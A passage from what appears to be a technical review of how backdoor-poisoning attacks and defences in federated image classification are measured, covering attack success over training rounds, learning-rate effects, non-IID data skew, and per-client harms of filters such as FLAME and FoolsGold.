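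| Poisoned clients | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Average | Worst | Fails 20% limit at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 10.1 | 27 | 40 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 96 | 15.6 | 96 | 40 |
| Z | 1 | 6 | 45 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.1 | 45 | 5 |

As poisoned clients are added, X gets steadily worse and Y collapses, while Z fails only against a small group. A filter that looks for similar updates, such as FoolsGold, could produce Z's pattern. X and Z have the same average, but an operator who expects five attackers should avoid Z. X and Y fail at the same number of poisoned clients, but at that point X lets through about a quarter of attempts and Y lets through nearly all of them.

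The worst case is the safest single number for an operator who doesn't know how many attackers to expect, but it depends on the largest number of poisoned clients tested. If the sweep had ended at 30, Y's worst ASR would have been 5%. The failure count has the same problem, and it should also include accuracy, because otherwise a defence could ruin the model and never be counted as failing.

A sweep with only three points can reverse the ranking of the defences. At 1, 10 and 30 attackers, all three defences stay under the 20% limit and Y looks best. More points would help most where a defence's assumptions stop holding, which is just above the assumed *f* for Multi-Krum and around half of the updates in a round for the median. Each point with few attackers needs several runs, because chance has the most influence there on whether the model learns the backdoor.

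## How much does the result depend on the round at which the model is tested?

Lian and colleagues measured the 87.0% ASR for four attackers on CIFAR-10 at the end of a 200-round attack. After another 100 rounds with only honest clients, ASR was 53.2%. Every point in a sweep over the number of poisoned clients also depends on when the experimenter tests the model, and the ranking of two defences can change from one round to another.

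### Why attack success moves

Under random selection, each poisoned client takes part in only some rounds. With one poisoned client in 100 and ten clients selected per round, the attacker's last update arrives on average nine rounds before the attack window closes, and honest clients have been overwriting it since. If the experimenter includes the attacker in every round, there is no such gap.

The network also affects how fast the backdoor fades. On MNIST, Lian and colleagues found that over 100 benign rounds, the ASR of four randomly selected attackers fell from 99.3% to 97.5% in the MLP and from 92.0% to 67.3% in the small CNN.

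Some defences add their own delay. FLDetector, for example, needs a history of each client's updates. If the server draws ten of 100 clients per round, each client takes part once every ten rounds on average, so collecting five updates from a client takes about 50 rounds. When Dao and colleagues ran FLDetector on CIFAR-10, it caught 20.0% of malicious updates in each of five very different attacks. The detection rate seems to have depended more on timing than on the type of attack. Against a fixed trigger, ASR was 51.9% with FLDetector and 58.2% without it.

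### During the attack, at its end and afterwards

ASR during the attack shows how quickly the backdoor takes hold, and ASR in the last attack rounds shows how strong it has become. Testing whether it lasts requires measurements after the attack ends. Lian and colleagues call success "exposure" while poisoning continues and "persistence" once only benign updates arrive. Of the 19 studies of multi-client attacks they reviewed, 12 reported no benign-only rounds and so provide no evidence on persistence.

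The table gives their own CIFAR-10 results with ResNet-18 and no defence. In the rows marked "overlapping", each of the four attackers used two neighbouring quarters of the trigger.

| Selection | Attackers | ASR at end of attack (%) | ASR 100 rounds later (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 200 rounds | One, whole trigger | 51.5 | 17.2 |
| Random, 200 rounds | Four, whole trigger | 87.0 | 53.2 |
| Random, 200 rounds | Four, separate quarters | 86.4 | 43.6 |
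| Random, 200 rounds | Four, overlapping | 88.4 | 56.6 |
| Forced, 20 rounds | One, whole trigger | 74.0 | 15.8 |
| Forced, 20 rounds | Four, whole trigger | 92.0 | 32.0 |
| Forced, 20 rounds | Four, separate quarters | 92.4 | 26.0 |
| Forced, 20 rounds | Four, overlapping | 93.0 | 36.1 |

When four attackers used the whole trigger, forced selection was 5 points ahead of random selection at the end of the attack and 21 points behind a hundred rounds later. Under random selection, overlapping pieces of the trigger led separate quarters by about 2 points, which a reader might dismiss as noise, but the lead grew to 13 points. In a test with magnified updates, the split trigger was 1.8 points ahead of the whole one just after the last injection and 12.8 points behind after 100 rounds.

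The earlier comparison's results for Multi-Krum, FLTrust, FLAME and clipping with noise all come from the end of the attack window. They can't show, for example, whether the backdoor left under FLTrust would have faded faster than the one left under FLAME.

### One number for a whole run

Papers summarise the curve in several ways. Many report ASR in the last round of training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) average it over all rounds in *Fedward*, which describes a clustering defence. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), whose defence *TrojanDam* tries to make the model itself harder to poison, average ASR over the final 20 rounds and call the result "BA", for backdoor accuracy. Dao and colleagues report three numbers: the mean over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the peak over all rounds, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds that ASR stays above 50% after the attack.

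Chen and colleagues, who tested attacks on FedAvg under realistic conditions, use the last tenth of the rounds. They report a mean and what they call a variance, although the formula takes a square root, so it is a standard deviation. For a run of *T* rounds, their mean is

$$\mu=\frac{\sum_{t=\lfloor 0.9T\rfloor}^{T}\text{ASR}_t}{\lfloor 0.1T\rfloor}$$

With *T* = 300, the formula adds up 31 values, from round 270 to round 300, but divides by 30, so an attack that succeeded every time would score 103.3%. Dividing by the number of rounds in the sum would correct this. The spread formula has the same mismatch.

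Suppose two hypothetical defences, A and B, each face a 300-round attack. With A, the attack success rate (ASR) is 30% in every round. With B, it alternates between 95% and 5% and happens to be 5% in the final round.

| Summary | A | B | Better defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round (%) | 30 | 5 | B |
| Mean over all rounds (%) | 30 | 50 | A |
| Mean over last 20 or 30 rounds (%) | 30 | 50 | A |
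| Peak (%) | 30 | 95 | A |
| Standard deviation over last tenth (points) | 0 | about 45 | A |

If the experiment had stopped one round earlier, A would have been 65 points better than B in the last round. Smoothing a plot can also hide the problem. Lian and colleagues draw most of their curves as five-round moving averages, and on such a plot B would vary only between 41% and 59%.

The choice of summary should depend on how the operator uses the model. If phones download a new version every round, the mean attack success rate over all rounds estimates how often a triggered input would have succeeded, and the peak gives the rate for the worst version anyone received. If the operator trains for a fixed period and releases one model, the rate at the end of the run matters most, and a mean over the last 20 or 30 rounds is a much steadier estimate of it than the last round alone.

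The mean over all rounds can also be misleading, because it includes the time the backdoor takes to develop. Suppose ASR climbs steadily from 0% to 100% over 100 rounds and then stays there. The mean is about 75% after 200 rounds and 95% after 1,000, although the final models are equally compromised. Dao and colleagues restrict their average to the end of the attack for this reason.

Chen and colleagues found that some attacks with a competitive mean result also varied widely between rounds, especially on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, Texas100 and Purchase100. This variation is within a single run, not between repeated runs.

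### Six hundred rounds under eight aggregation rules

The fullest published picture of how these summaries diverge comes from Dao and colleagues. For CIFAR-10 they trained a ResNet-18 with FedAvg and no attackers for 2,000 rounds, to an accuracy of 74.0%. They then ran another 300 attack-free rounds with the defence switched on, so that the model could adjust to it. The attack lasted 300 rounds. One client in ten was poisoned, the server selected clients at random, and poisoned clients put the trigger on 20 of every 64 training images. Training continued for 300 rounds after the attackers stopped. These are the results for a fixed trigger:

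| Rule | Mean ASR, last 30 attack rounds (%) | Peak ASR (%) | Lifespan (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 58.2 | 70.5 | 263 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 59.4 | 127 |
| Median | 59.5 | 90.9 | 6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 94.6 | 20 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 95.9 | 70 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 99.6 | 30 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 20.2 | 0 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 100.0 | 97 |

On the first measure, the median is no better than having no defence. Its peak is 20 points worse than FedAvg's, but ASR fell below 50% within six rounds of the attack's end, compared with 263 rounds under FedAvg. An operator who expects a constant attack would see no reason to use the median, but it might appeal strongly to one who expects a short attack. Krum is the only rule that does well on all three measures, but it fails against other triggers. With IBA, which optimises its trigger, ASR under Krum was 100% and stayed above the threshold to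 the end.

Under RLR, ASR averaged 11.3% over the last 30 rounds, so it can have been above 50% in at most six of them. Yet it was above 50% for 97 rounds after the attack, when no client was adding the trigger to its data. The gap was wider with a trigger made of rare inputs, where ASR averaged 2.8% over the last 30 rounds, which allows at most one round above 50%, but the lifespan was 133 rounds. ASR must therefore have risen at about the time the attackers left, or later.

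One possible reason is that RLR reverses the server's step wherever clients disagree, so it could sometimes reverse the honest training that would otherwise erase the backdoor. The other possible reason is that the model was unstable. RLR reached only 27.9% accuracy when trained from scratch, and a model that predicts the attacker's target class for every input has an ASR of 100%. Accuracy in those rounds would help show which explanation is right, but the benchmark's accuracy figures come from separate runs without attackers. Either way, the 11.3% is a poor description of RLR's safety on CIFAR-10 (on FEMNIST its peak ASR was only 0.2%).

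Lifespan can also mislead, because it depends on whether ASR is above a threshold of 50%. A backdoor that holds at 49% for 300 rounds has a lifespan of 0, while one that holds at 51% lasts the whole test. When attackers divided the trigger among themselves under FedAvg, the lifespan was 0 because ASR never got above 46.1%, so the score doesn't show how fast the backdoor faded. A lifespan of 299 means that ASR was still above 50% when the test ended. IBA has this score under seven of the eight rules, but its trigger reached an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning. If ASR without poisoning is already above 50%, the lifespan would never end, even if honest clients completely removed the backdoor.

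### The server's learning rate sets the pace

The server's learning rate η scales both the poisoning and the recovery. Dao and colleagues varied η for a fixed trigger under FedAvg. At higher rates, the backdoor developed faster and reached a higher ASR during the attack, but then faded quickly. At η = 0.1, it developed slowly but lasted much longer.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. Let *b* be the strength of the backdoor, and suppose that one benign round at η = 1 would remove a fraction *c* of it. Then after the attack

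$$b_{t+1}=(1-\eta c)\,b_t$$

With *c* = 0.05, the backdoor loses half its strength in about 14 rounds at η = 1, 27 rounds at η = 0.5 and 138 rounds at η = 0.1. A lower η slows the effect of poisoned updates by the same factor, so 300 rounds of attack at η = 0.1 have roughly the same effect as 30 rounds at η = 1. Two experiments that both test at round 300 can therefore measure the attack at very different stages.

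The learning rate may explain much of the table above. Suppose FedAvg and norm clipping ran at the benchmark's standard rate of 0.1, while the median, trimmed mean, RFA and FoolsGold applied their result in full. That difference alone would give the first two low peaks and long lifespans, and the other four high peaks and short lifespans. The median's lifespan of 6 would then be no evidence that taking a median helps a model recover. Comparing the median with FedAvg at both rates would show how much the median itself contributes.

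Dao and colleagues recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise. This is reasonable for an operator who doesn't know how long an attack will last, though the best value presumably depends on how often attackers take part.

### Detection that comes late, and detection that wears off

A filter's detection rate can also change during training. Dai and colleagues tracked two filters on CIFAR-10 while attackers took part in every round. BackdoorIndicator missed the early poisoned updates, and ASR rose to 40% before detection became stable. FreqFed, which compares updates by their frequency components, detected about 80% of poisoned updates in the first 100 rounds, but the effects of those it missed built up in the global model. Poisoned updates then became harder to tell from benign ones, and detection got worse.

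FreqFed's decline was clearest when attackers who split the trigger made up 40% of the clients in each round. It caught over 90% of their updates at first, but ASR still reached about 40% by round 600, 170 rounds into the attack. After about 300 rounds of attack, ASR was 60%. Later, detection fell below 80% and ASR rose above 90%.

Those early results are less surprising given the number of poisoned updates that got past the filter. The attackers sent four of the ten updates in each round, so a filter that catches 90% of them lets through an average of 0.4 per round. Lian and colleagues' undefended runs with four poisoned clients in 100 had the same average rate, and the split trigger reached 86.4% in 200 rounds. Even with 90% detection, an attack that starts with this many poisoned clients can succeed given enough rounds.

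An average detection rate over the run would miss this. A filter that catches nothing for 100 rounds and 96% for the next 500 averages 80%, as does one that catches 80% throughout, but the first leaves the attacker unopposed for 100 rounds. PFedBA, an attack that optimises its trigger, reached an ASR of around 80% in only ten rounds under all the existing defences that Dai and colleagues tested.

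In their own defence, which does no filtering, the server trains the model on unrelated images with random labels before sending it out each round, so that the parameters a backdoor would use are already occupied. Against one attack, which blends its trigger into the whole image, ASR averaged 10.0% over the last 20 of 600 attack rounds, compared with 79.5% without a defence. But the backdoor can keep growing after that. In a longer run in the same paper, with the same kind of attack and the same default settings, ASR reached 35% at round 2,104.

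They call the round at which ASR first reaches 35% the "effective length". This measure is useful because it shows how long the defence works, but it counts from the start of training, and their attacks normally began at round 430. Raising the number of unrelated images from 200 to 400 moved the effective length from round 588 to round 1,874, which they describe as about three times longer. If we count from round 430, the defence lasted 158 rounds with 200 images and 1,444 with 400, which is about nine times longer. The extra images lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 87.6%.

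### Where training starts

The same round number can correspond to different stages of training in different papers. Dai and colleagues regard round 400 on CIFAR-10 as early in training, with accuracy around 78%. Dao and colleagues treat their model as converged after 2,000 rounds, at 74.0% accuracy. In the run that Lian and colleagues used for calibration, the starting model had 83.0% accuracy after 450 rounds. The accuracy at the start of the attack and how fast it is still rising are together more informative than the round number.

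The round at which an attack starts can favour the attacker or the defence. Early in training, honest updates are large and overwrite a backdoor quickly, which is why Dai and colleagues didn't begin their attacks even sooner. Once the model has converged, honest clients change it less and a backdoor can survive longer. But BackdoorIndicator's detection was also weakest early in training. An experiment that starts from a finished model would not show that weakness, and one that covers only the first few hundred rounds might exaggerate it.

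A model that is still improving also needs a baseline from the same round. The undefended models of Lian and colleagues averaged 85.7% accuracy at the end of the attack, after 200 more rounds of training. A defence that blocked every update would have kept the model at its starting accuracy. A comparison with the starting model would then show no loss of accuracy, even though the defence had prevented all further learning.

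### Choosing a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from one round. If researchers save many checkpoints and report only the best, they will overstate how well the defence works. Suppose ASR fluctuates around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 30 saved checkpoints vary independently. The lowest ASR among them will be about 10% on average and the highest about 50%, so someone could use the same run to promote either a defence or an attack. In practice, neighbouring rounds give similar results, so the range would be narrower, but reporting the best checkpoint would still overstate the defence.

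The operator can't choose the checkpoint with the lowest attack success rate (ASR), because measuring ASR requires the trigger. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy is more realistic if the server has clean test data, and it is fair as long as the researchers fix this rule in advance and report the chosen model's ASR, whatever it is. Reporting the peak ASR is also selective, but it favours the attacker. The peak tends to rise with the number of rounds tested, so peaks from a 300-round run and a 1,000-round run aren't comparable.

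Accuracy and ASR also have to come from the same round. If defence B's model were 85% accurate in the rounds when its ASR is 95%, and 60% accurate in the rounds when its ASR is 5%, a table with the best value of each would show 85% accuracy and 5% ASR for B, even though its model never had both in the same round. Lian and colleagues' checklist for this kind of experiment includes clean accuracy at every reported time.

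The benchmark's figures for RLR don't meet this standard, because the 27.9% accuracy and the 11.3% ASR come from different models. RLR's model under attack may have been far more accurate than 27.9%, or its accuracy may have been collapsing and recovering from round to round.

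## Why do defences fail when clients hold different data?

A filter that works almost perfectly when clients have similar data can be nearly useless when their data differs. In *FedDLAD*, Ding, Yang and Huang tested an outlier detector on three image datasets, splitting each among clients evenly and then unevenly. The attack success rate was at most 0.5% with even splits, but with uneven splits it was 50.0% on CIFAR-10, 85.6% on SVHN and 96.3% on Fashion-MNIST.

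### How honest updates hide poisoned ones

Most filters assume that honest updates lie close together and poisoned ones lie further away. Real updates have millions of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows the idea. If clients have similar data, five honest updates might all fall within one unit of a centre at (10, 0), while a poisoned update lands at (9, 4), about four units away. The server can then reject every update more than two units from the centre without losing an honest one.

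Now suppose the honest clients hold different labels. Training mostly on cats moves the model in a different direction from training mostly on trucks, so the honest updates might land at (10, 7), (12, −6), (4, 5), (15, 1) and (9, −7). Their average is still (10, 0), but each is now between 5.1 and 7.8 units from it. The poisoned update, still at (9, 4), is 4.1 units from that average. This is closer than any honest update, so a distance cutoff that removed the poisoned update would also remove all the honest ones.

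Poisoned clients' updates spread out too, which is how FoolsGold came to miss them in the earlier two-class test.

Some filters check how each client's model behaves, but uneven labels can mislead them too. FLShield has other clients measure a model's errors class by class. An honest client with only cat and dog images will submit a model that is bad at recognising trucks, which can look like damage from a backdoor. CrowdGuard compares the activations inside each model. An honest model trained mostly on cats predicts "cat" too often, much as a backdoored model favours the attacker's label.

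### Four kinds of skew

Ye and colleagues tested four kinds of difference between clients:

| Skew | What differs | Example | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | How common each class is | A specialist hospital sees more cases of one disease | Two or three classes per client, or a Dirichlet split at α = 0.5 or 0.1 |
| Feature | What members of a class look like | People write the same digit differently | More random noise for some clients than others, or one set of writers per client |
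| Quantity | How much data each client has | A large bank has more customers than a small one | Client sizes drawn from a Dirichlet distribution at α = 0.5 |
| Mixed | Several of these at once | Shoppers differ in what they buy and how often | Loan applications grouped by the applicant's state |

The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) also lists concept shift, where clients give the same input different labels. For example, one person may label a newsletter as spam while another does not. Ye and colleagues left concept shift out as uncommon, but it may be the hardest case for a filter, because an honest client that labels inputs differently behaves much like a poisoned one.

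### Nine filters on uneven data

Ye and colleagues tested nine filters on six datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CINIC-10 (a larger collection with CIFAR-10's classes), two sets of handwritten characters and the loan records. By default, 30% of the 100 clients were malicious, and the server selected 25 clients per round. The poisoned clients split a trigger among themselves and put it on 20% of their data. The researchers chose this attack because they expected any filter that failed against it to do even worse against more advanced ones. A filter again counted as successful if it kept the ASR below 20% and reduced accuracy by at most 3%.

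These are the main failures they describe:

| Filter | What it examines | Where it failed | ASR there (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Distances between whole updates | α = 0.1 | 91.9 |
| FreqFed | Distances between frequency components | α = 0.1 | 93.5 |
| FLDetector | Departure from a predicted update | α = 0.1 | 96.3 |
| FLShield | Errors on other clients' data | α = 0.1, two classes per client | above 93 |
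| FoolsGold | Similarity of the models' last layers | All label skew | above 92 |
| CrowdGuard | Signals inside the models | Label and quantity skew | above 90 |
| FL-Defender | Last layers, compared with a median | All label skew | above 95 |
| FLTrust | Distance from the server's own update | Nearly everywhere | above 92 |
| Multi-metrics | Three distances, each summed over clients | Nearly everywhere | generally above 90 |

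Label skew did the most damage to the defences, and the damage increased with the skew. Several filters worked at α = 0.5 or with three classes per client but failed at the more skewed settings of α = 0.1 or two classes. FLTrust's detection rate of about half is no better than rejecting half of all clients at random would achieve.

Noise in the images made almost no difference. Most filters also succeeded on FEMNIST, where each client has different writers, but Ye and colleagues think this is because the task is easy. Quantity skew, where clients hold different amounts of data, weakened FLAME, FreqFed and CrowdGuard. For the first two, this was because a poisoned client with few images learned less of the backdoor, so its update looked more like an honest one.

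On the loan records, only FoolsGold and FL-Defender succeeded, although both had failed under label skew. Both defences use only the model's last layer, which is especially sensitive to a client's mix of labels. The loan records had a similar mix from state to state, so the backdoor was easier to detect.

A small α makes the amount of data per client uneven, as well as the labels. FLAME stopped the attack on CIFAR-10 when each client had two classes but failed at α = 0.1, where a client has four or five classes on average, so having few classes can't be the whole explanation. The two-class split gives each client about 500 images. The Dirichlet split has the same average, but at α = 0.1 the standard deviation is about 470. With the batch size and three passes used here, a client with 500 images takes 24 training steps per round and one with 50 takes three. Some of the harm that papers attribute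 to uneven labels is probably due to these differences in client size.

### Feature skew in a harder test

The finding that feature skew hardly matters comes from a mild test. The noisiest client's images had added noise with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their two cases are far from sufficient to represent real differences.

Tan, Li and colleagues tested much larger differences in image appearance in *DoBlock*. Their Digits collection combines four sources, including scanned handwriting and photographed house numbers, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Under FLAME, ASR was 95.9% on Digits and 100% on PACS. But 40% of clients were malicious, half of their data was poisoned, and labels were also uneven across clients (α = 0.5). These results show that FLAME can fail when both images and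 labels differ between clients and the attack is heavy, but they don't show how much of the failure was due to the images' appearance.

### The defence boundary

Ye and colleagues then tested three of the best filters on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 while increasing label skew step by step, from ten classes per client to one and from α = 1.0 to α = 0.1. They concluded that every filter has a "defence boundary", a level of skew beyond which it stops working. On CIFAR-10, FLAME failed once α fell below about 0.4. FLShield failed on CINIC-10 even when the data was IID, so skew can't explain that failure.

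Other experiments put FLAME's boundary elsewhere. Abacha, Teo and colleagues (2026), in *FedSurrogate*, compared their own filter with seven others, including FLAME, at α = 0.5. Ding and colleagues tested FLAME at two values of α, and Lian and colleagues' result comes from the earlier comparison of four defences. All of these figures are for CIFAR-10:

| Experiment | Malicious clients | α | ASR under FLAME (%) |
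|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 30% | 0.5 | below 20 |
| Abacha and colleagues | 20% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Lian and colleagues | 4% | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| Ding and colleagues | 20% | 0.5 | 78.3 |
| Ding and colleagues | 20% | 1 | 16.0 |

With a success limit of 20%, the boundary in Ding and colleagues' results lies somewhere between α = 0.5 and α = 1, even though they had fewer attackers than Ye and colleagues. On MNIST the trend reversed, with an ASR of 22.6% at α = 0.5 and 99.2% under the milder skew of α = 1. The difference in attacks is one likely reason the studies disagree. Ding and colleagues' attackers relabelled images from only one class, which may have changed their updates less, and filters often work better against heavier poisoning. The figure of 0.4 therefore applies to FLAME against one attack and isn't a safe limit for other settings.

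Uneven data can also weaken the attack. *FedLSG* (2026), which proposes a defence for models trained on networks of linked records, found that models trained on IID splits were consistently more vulnerable than those trained on uneven ones. It attributes this to poisoned updates influencing clients more easily when their data is similar. An ASR measured on uneven data can therefore reflect both a weaker attack and a weaker filter.

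### More attackers should move the boundary

Ye and colleagues kept the malicious fraction at 30% throughout, so they didn't measure how the boundary depends on the number of attackers. There is a theoretical reason to expect that it does. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that when honest clients' data differs, training can withstand a malicious fraction *f*/*n* only if

$$\frac{f}{n}<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

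Here *B* measures how fast the disagreement between honest clients grows as their average gradient (the direction of their next training step) gets larger. The limit is the familiar one half at *B* = 0, and falls to 33% at *B* = 1 and 17% at *B* = 2. A 30% share of malicious clients reaches the limit at *B* ≈ 1.2, and a 10% share at *B* ≈ 2.8. The theorem is about whether training still finds a good model, so these numbers don't apply directly to backdoors. But if backdoor defences behave similarly, the boundary is a curve relating skew to the number of attackers, and Ye and colleagues measured only one point on it for each filter and dataset.

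Their finding that defences generally succeeded when they detected more than 95% of attackers probably also depends on the fraction of clients that are malicious. In their experiments, a defence with a 95% detection rate let through about 0.4 poisoned updates per round. If only 4% of clients were malicious, a round of 25 would contain one poisoned update on average, and a defence that detected about 63% of them would let through the same number. This is consistent with Lian and colleagues' runs, where FLTrust admitted most of the few poisoned updates but still limited the backdoor.

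### When every honest client has one class

At the extreme, each honest client holds a single class. Suppose a client has unusual pictures that no one else has and labels them all "truck". The client is honest if the pictures show trucks, but is planting a backdoor if they show aircraft. It trains the same way in both cases, so the server can't tell from the update alone whether the labels are true. No other client has similar pictures to check the update against.

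Ye and colleagues tested the nine filters on CIFAR-10 with clients that held different data and an attack that relabels rare inputs, and eight failed. Two filters rated malicious clients above honest ones because the global model had learned more from the attackers' consistent updates than from the honest clients' varied ones. FLDetector could predict malicious updates better than honest ones, and FLShield scored malicious models as better.

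Only FoolsGold worked, because the malicious clients drew their images from the same source and so sent very similar updates. It detected this similarity rather than the false labels, and Ye and colleagues expect that an attacker could avoid detection by making its updates less alike. FoolsGold may also have penalised honest clients. With ten classes and 100 clients, about ten clients share each class, and their updates should also be similar. Ye and colleagues report ASR and the share of attackers detected for this test, but neither metric counts honest clients that were wrongly penalised.

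### How far the pessimism reaches

Ye and colleagues conclude that better filters can help only marginally, because honest and malicious clients will remain indistinguishable when data is uneven. The one-class case supports this for filters that use only clients' updates. But data in most federated systems is less uneven than that, so the limits of filtering there have to be measured. Their conclusion also doesn't extend to defences that do something other than reject clients, because they didn't test any.

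In Ding and colleagues' defence, an outlier detector first sorts the clients. A second step then examines each parameter separately, works out the normal range of values across clients, and reverses the sign of any value outside it. On uneven data, this cut average ASR from 77.3% to 3.9%. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) instead changes local training so that honest clients' updates agree more in direction and length, which should make poisoned ones easier to spot.

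Although their conclusion is bleak, Ye and colleagues still recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where clients' data differs only mildly. Where the data differs more, they suggest personalised federated learning, in which each client has its own model. Clients can share only some of their parameters, as in FL-PLAS, or fine-tune the shared model on their own data to gradually remove the backdoor.

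Tan and colleagues obtained strong results with the first approach by having clients share a small module that adjusts the style of an image and keep the classifier private. ASR was 0.7% on Digits and 2.2% on PACS, and accuracy was 8.2 and 6.5 points higher than under FedAvg. But personalisation doesn't guarantee safety. In *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) combined a personalised method called MetaFed with two simple defences. On FEMNIST, average ASR was relatively low and accuracy stayed high, but by their count the attack still compromised over 60% of honest clients.

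### Accuracy lost by clients with rare data

A filter that rejects unusual updates tends to reject honest clients with unusual data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes research by Touat and colleagues showing that this can particularly affect minority groups. Judging clients by their errors instead of their updates doesn't avoid the problem. *FedPCA* (2025) found that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have higher losses than ordinary clients, so reducing the weight of one group also reduces the weight of the other.

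A defence can do serious harm to a few clients with little effect on average accuracy. Suppose three of 100 clients write in a script that no one else uses, and the filter always excludes them. If their accuracy falls from 90% to 10% and nobody else's changes, average accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, which is still within Ye and colleagues' limit of 3%.

Tan and colleagues report accuracy separately for each type of picture in PACS:

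| Accuracy (%) | Photos | Paintings | Cartoons | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.6 | 75.8 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 85.8 |
| FLAME | 99.7 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 41.7 | 78.4 |

FLAME raised the model's accuracy on photographs and paintings but lowered it by 47 points on sketches, as would be expected if it mostly excluded clients with sketches. Average accuracy fell by only 7.3 points. FLAME also failed to protect the clients with sketches from the backdoor, since the attack success rate was 100% for every type of picture.

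The overall false alarm rate doesn't show which honest clients a filter excludes. In Abacha and colleagues' experiments, FLAME caught at least 99.8% of poisoned updates but rejected about 32% of honest ones. Model accuracy with FLAME was 6.8 points lower than with FedAvg on CIFAR-10 and 13.0 points lower on CIFAR-100. (The paper's text gives losses of 4.35 and 9.93 points, but these are the gaps between FLAME and the paper's own defence.) A false alarm rate of 32% could mean that every honest client misses about a third of the rounds, or that about a third of honest clients never contribute, which would be much worse for clients with rare data.

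FLAME's design may explain most of the false alarms that Abacha and colleagues attribute to uneven data. FLAME needs a majority cluster, which with 20 clients means at least 11. If it keeps 11 of the 16 honest clients, it rejects 31% of them. The measured rate was almost the same on all four datasets, from MNIST to CIFAR-100. In Dao and colleagues' attack-free rounds of ten clients, keeping the minimum of six would mean rejecting 40%, close to the 39.3% they measured.

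### Attack success differs between clients too

Lai and colleagues calculate accuracy and ASR for each client's own test data and then average over clients, so a client with little data counts as much as one with a lot. They also rank honest clients by the sum of the two scores and report ASR for groups of clients. On FEMNIST it varied widely:

| Honest clients, by rank | ASR (%) | Similarity to the attacker's labels |
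|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 98.5 | 0.95 |
| Rest of the top 25% | 67.1 | 0.91 |
| Rest of the top 50% | 58.2 | 0.90 |
| Bottom 50% | 31.6 | 0.85 |

The average across groups, weighted by size, is about 47%, far from the figure for either the top or the bottom group. The last column shows how closely each group's mix of labels matches that of the attacker's data, with 1 meaning identical proportions. Clients whose data resembled the attacker's were more at risk.

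Part of this spread comes from ranking clients by their measured ASR. FEMNIST clients have an average of about 36 test images each, so even if every client had the same true ASR of 47%, chance would spread the measured values by about eight points either side. That could lift the top 1% to roughly 70%, but not to 98.5%. A bigger concern is that Lai and colleagues' formula counts every test image, including those that already belong to the attacker's target class. If they calculated ASR that way, a client with mostly target-class images would rank near the top even without a backdoor, and label skew produces such clients.

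*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026), a benchmark for systems where clients exchange models without a server, reports the lowest accuracy and the highest ASR among honest clients. A badly affected client will show up in these figures, but they tend to get worse as the number of clients grows because there are more chances for an extreme result. Comparing them between studies therefore requires similar numbers of clients and enough test images per client.

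## What can a comparison across datasets establish?

Dao and colleagues tested Krum against the same kind of rare-input trigger on two datasets, poisoning 10% of clients in each test. The attack success rate (ASR) was 32.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on FEMNIST. The two tests differ in much more than their images, so we can't tell from these results whether the gap is due to the change from photographs to handwriting or to something else.

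### What changes along with the pictures

The table gives the two set-ups. The shares, averages and waiting times follow from the benchmark's published counts.

| | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 32 × 32, colour | 28 × 28, grey |
| Classes | 10 | 62 |
| Fixed trigger | 5 × 5 pixels, 2.4% of the image | 4 × 4 pixels, 2.0% of the image |
| Network | ResNet-18 | LeNet, a much smaller one |
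| Clients | 100 | 3,550 |
| Clients per round | 10 | 30 |
| Images per client, on average | 500 | 227 |
| Average wait between a client's turns | 10 rounds | 118 rounds |
| Division of data | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | One writer per client |

With a tenth of clients poisoned, a round contains on average one poisoned update on CIFAR-10 and three on FEMNIST. About a third of CIFAR-10 rounds have no attacker, compared with 4% of FEMNIST rounds. The rare-input attack must also change, because its trigger is a set of unusual pictures, and unusual photographs are no use for testing on handwriting.

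Changing the network alone can greatly change the results. When Ye and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, filters failed more often. Lian and colleagues tested a split trigger on undefended Fashion-MNIST models and measured an ASR of 40.6% with a small CNN and over 99% with ResNet-18. A reader who saw only the CNN result on Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet result on CIFAR-10 might easily attribute the gap to the images.

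The meaning of an ASR also depends on the number of classes. A model that guesses at random gives the attacker's label to 10% of inputs on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but to only 1.6% on FEMNIST, which has 62. An ASR of 10% could therefore be the result of random guessing on CIFAR-10 and a sign of a weak backdoor on FEMNIST.

Sometimes it isn't clear which dataset a figure belongs to. Dao and colleagues print their attack-free accuracies in an appendix section on FEMNIST, but the table isn't labelled with a dataset, and FedAvg's 74.8% is also close to the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 model. If the figures come from FEMNIST, Krum's modest loss of accuracy there doesn't conflict with its much larger loss on CIFAR-10 in the *Lockdown* experiments.

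### The same α on different data

Two experiments can both use α = 0.5 and still divide their data very differently. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-100 spreads them over ten times as many classes. Here is what the Dirichlet distribution implies for 100 clients when the experimenter divides one class at a time:

| At α = 0.5, for a typical client | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
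|---|---|---|
| Average number of images per class | 50 | 5 |
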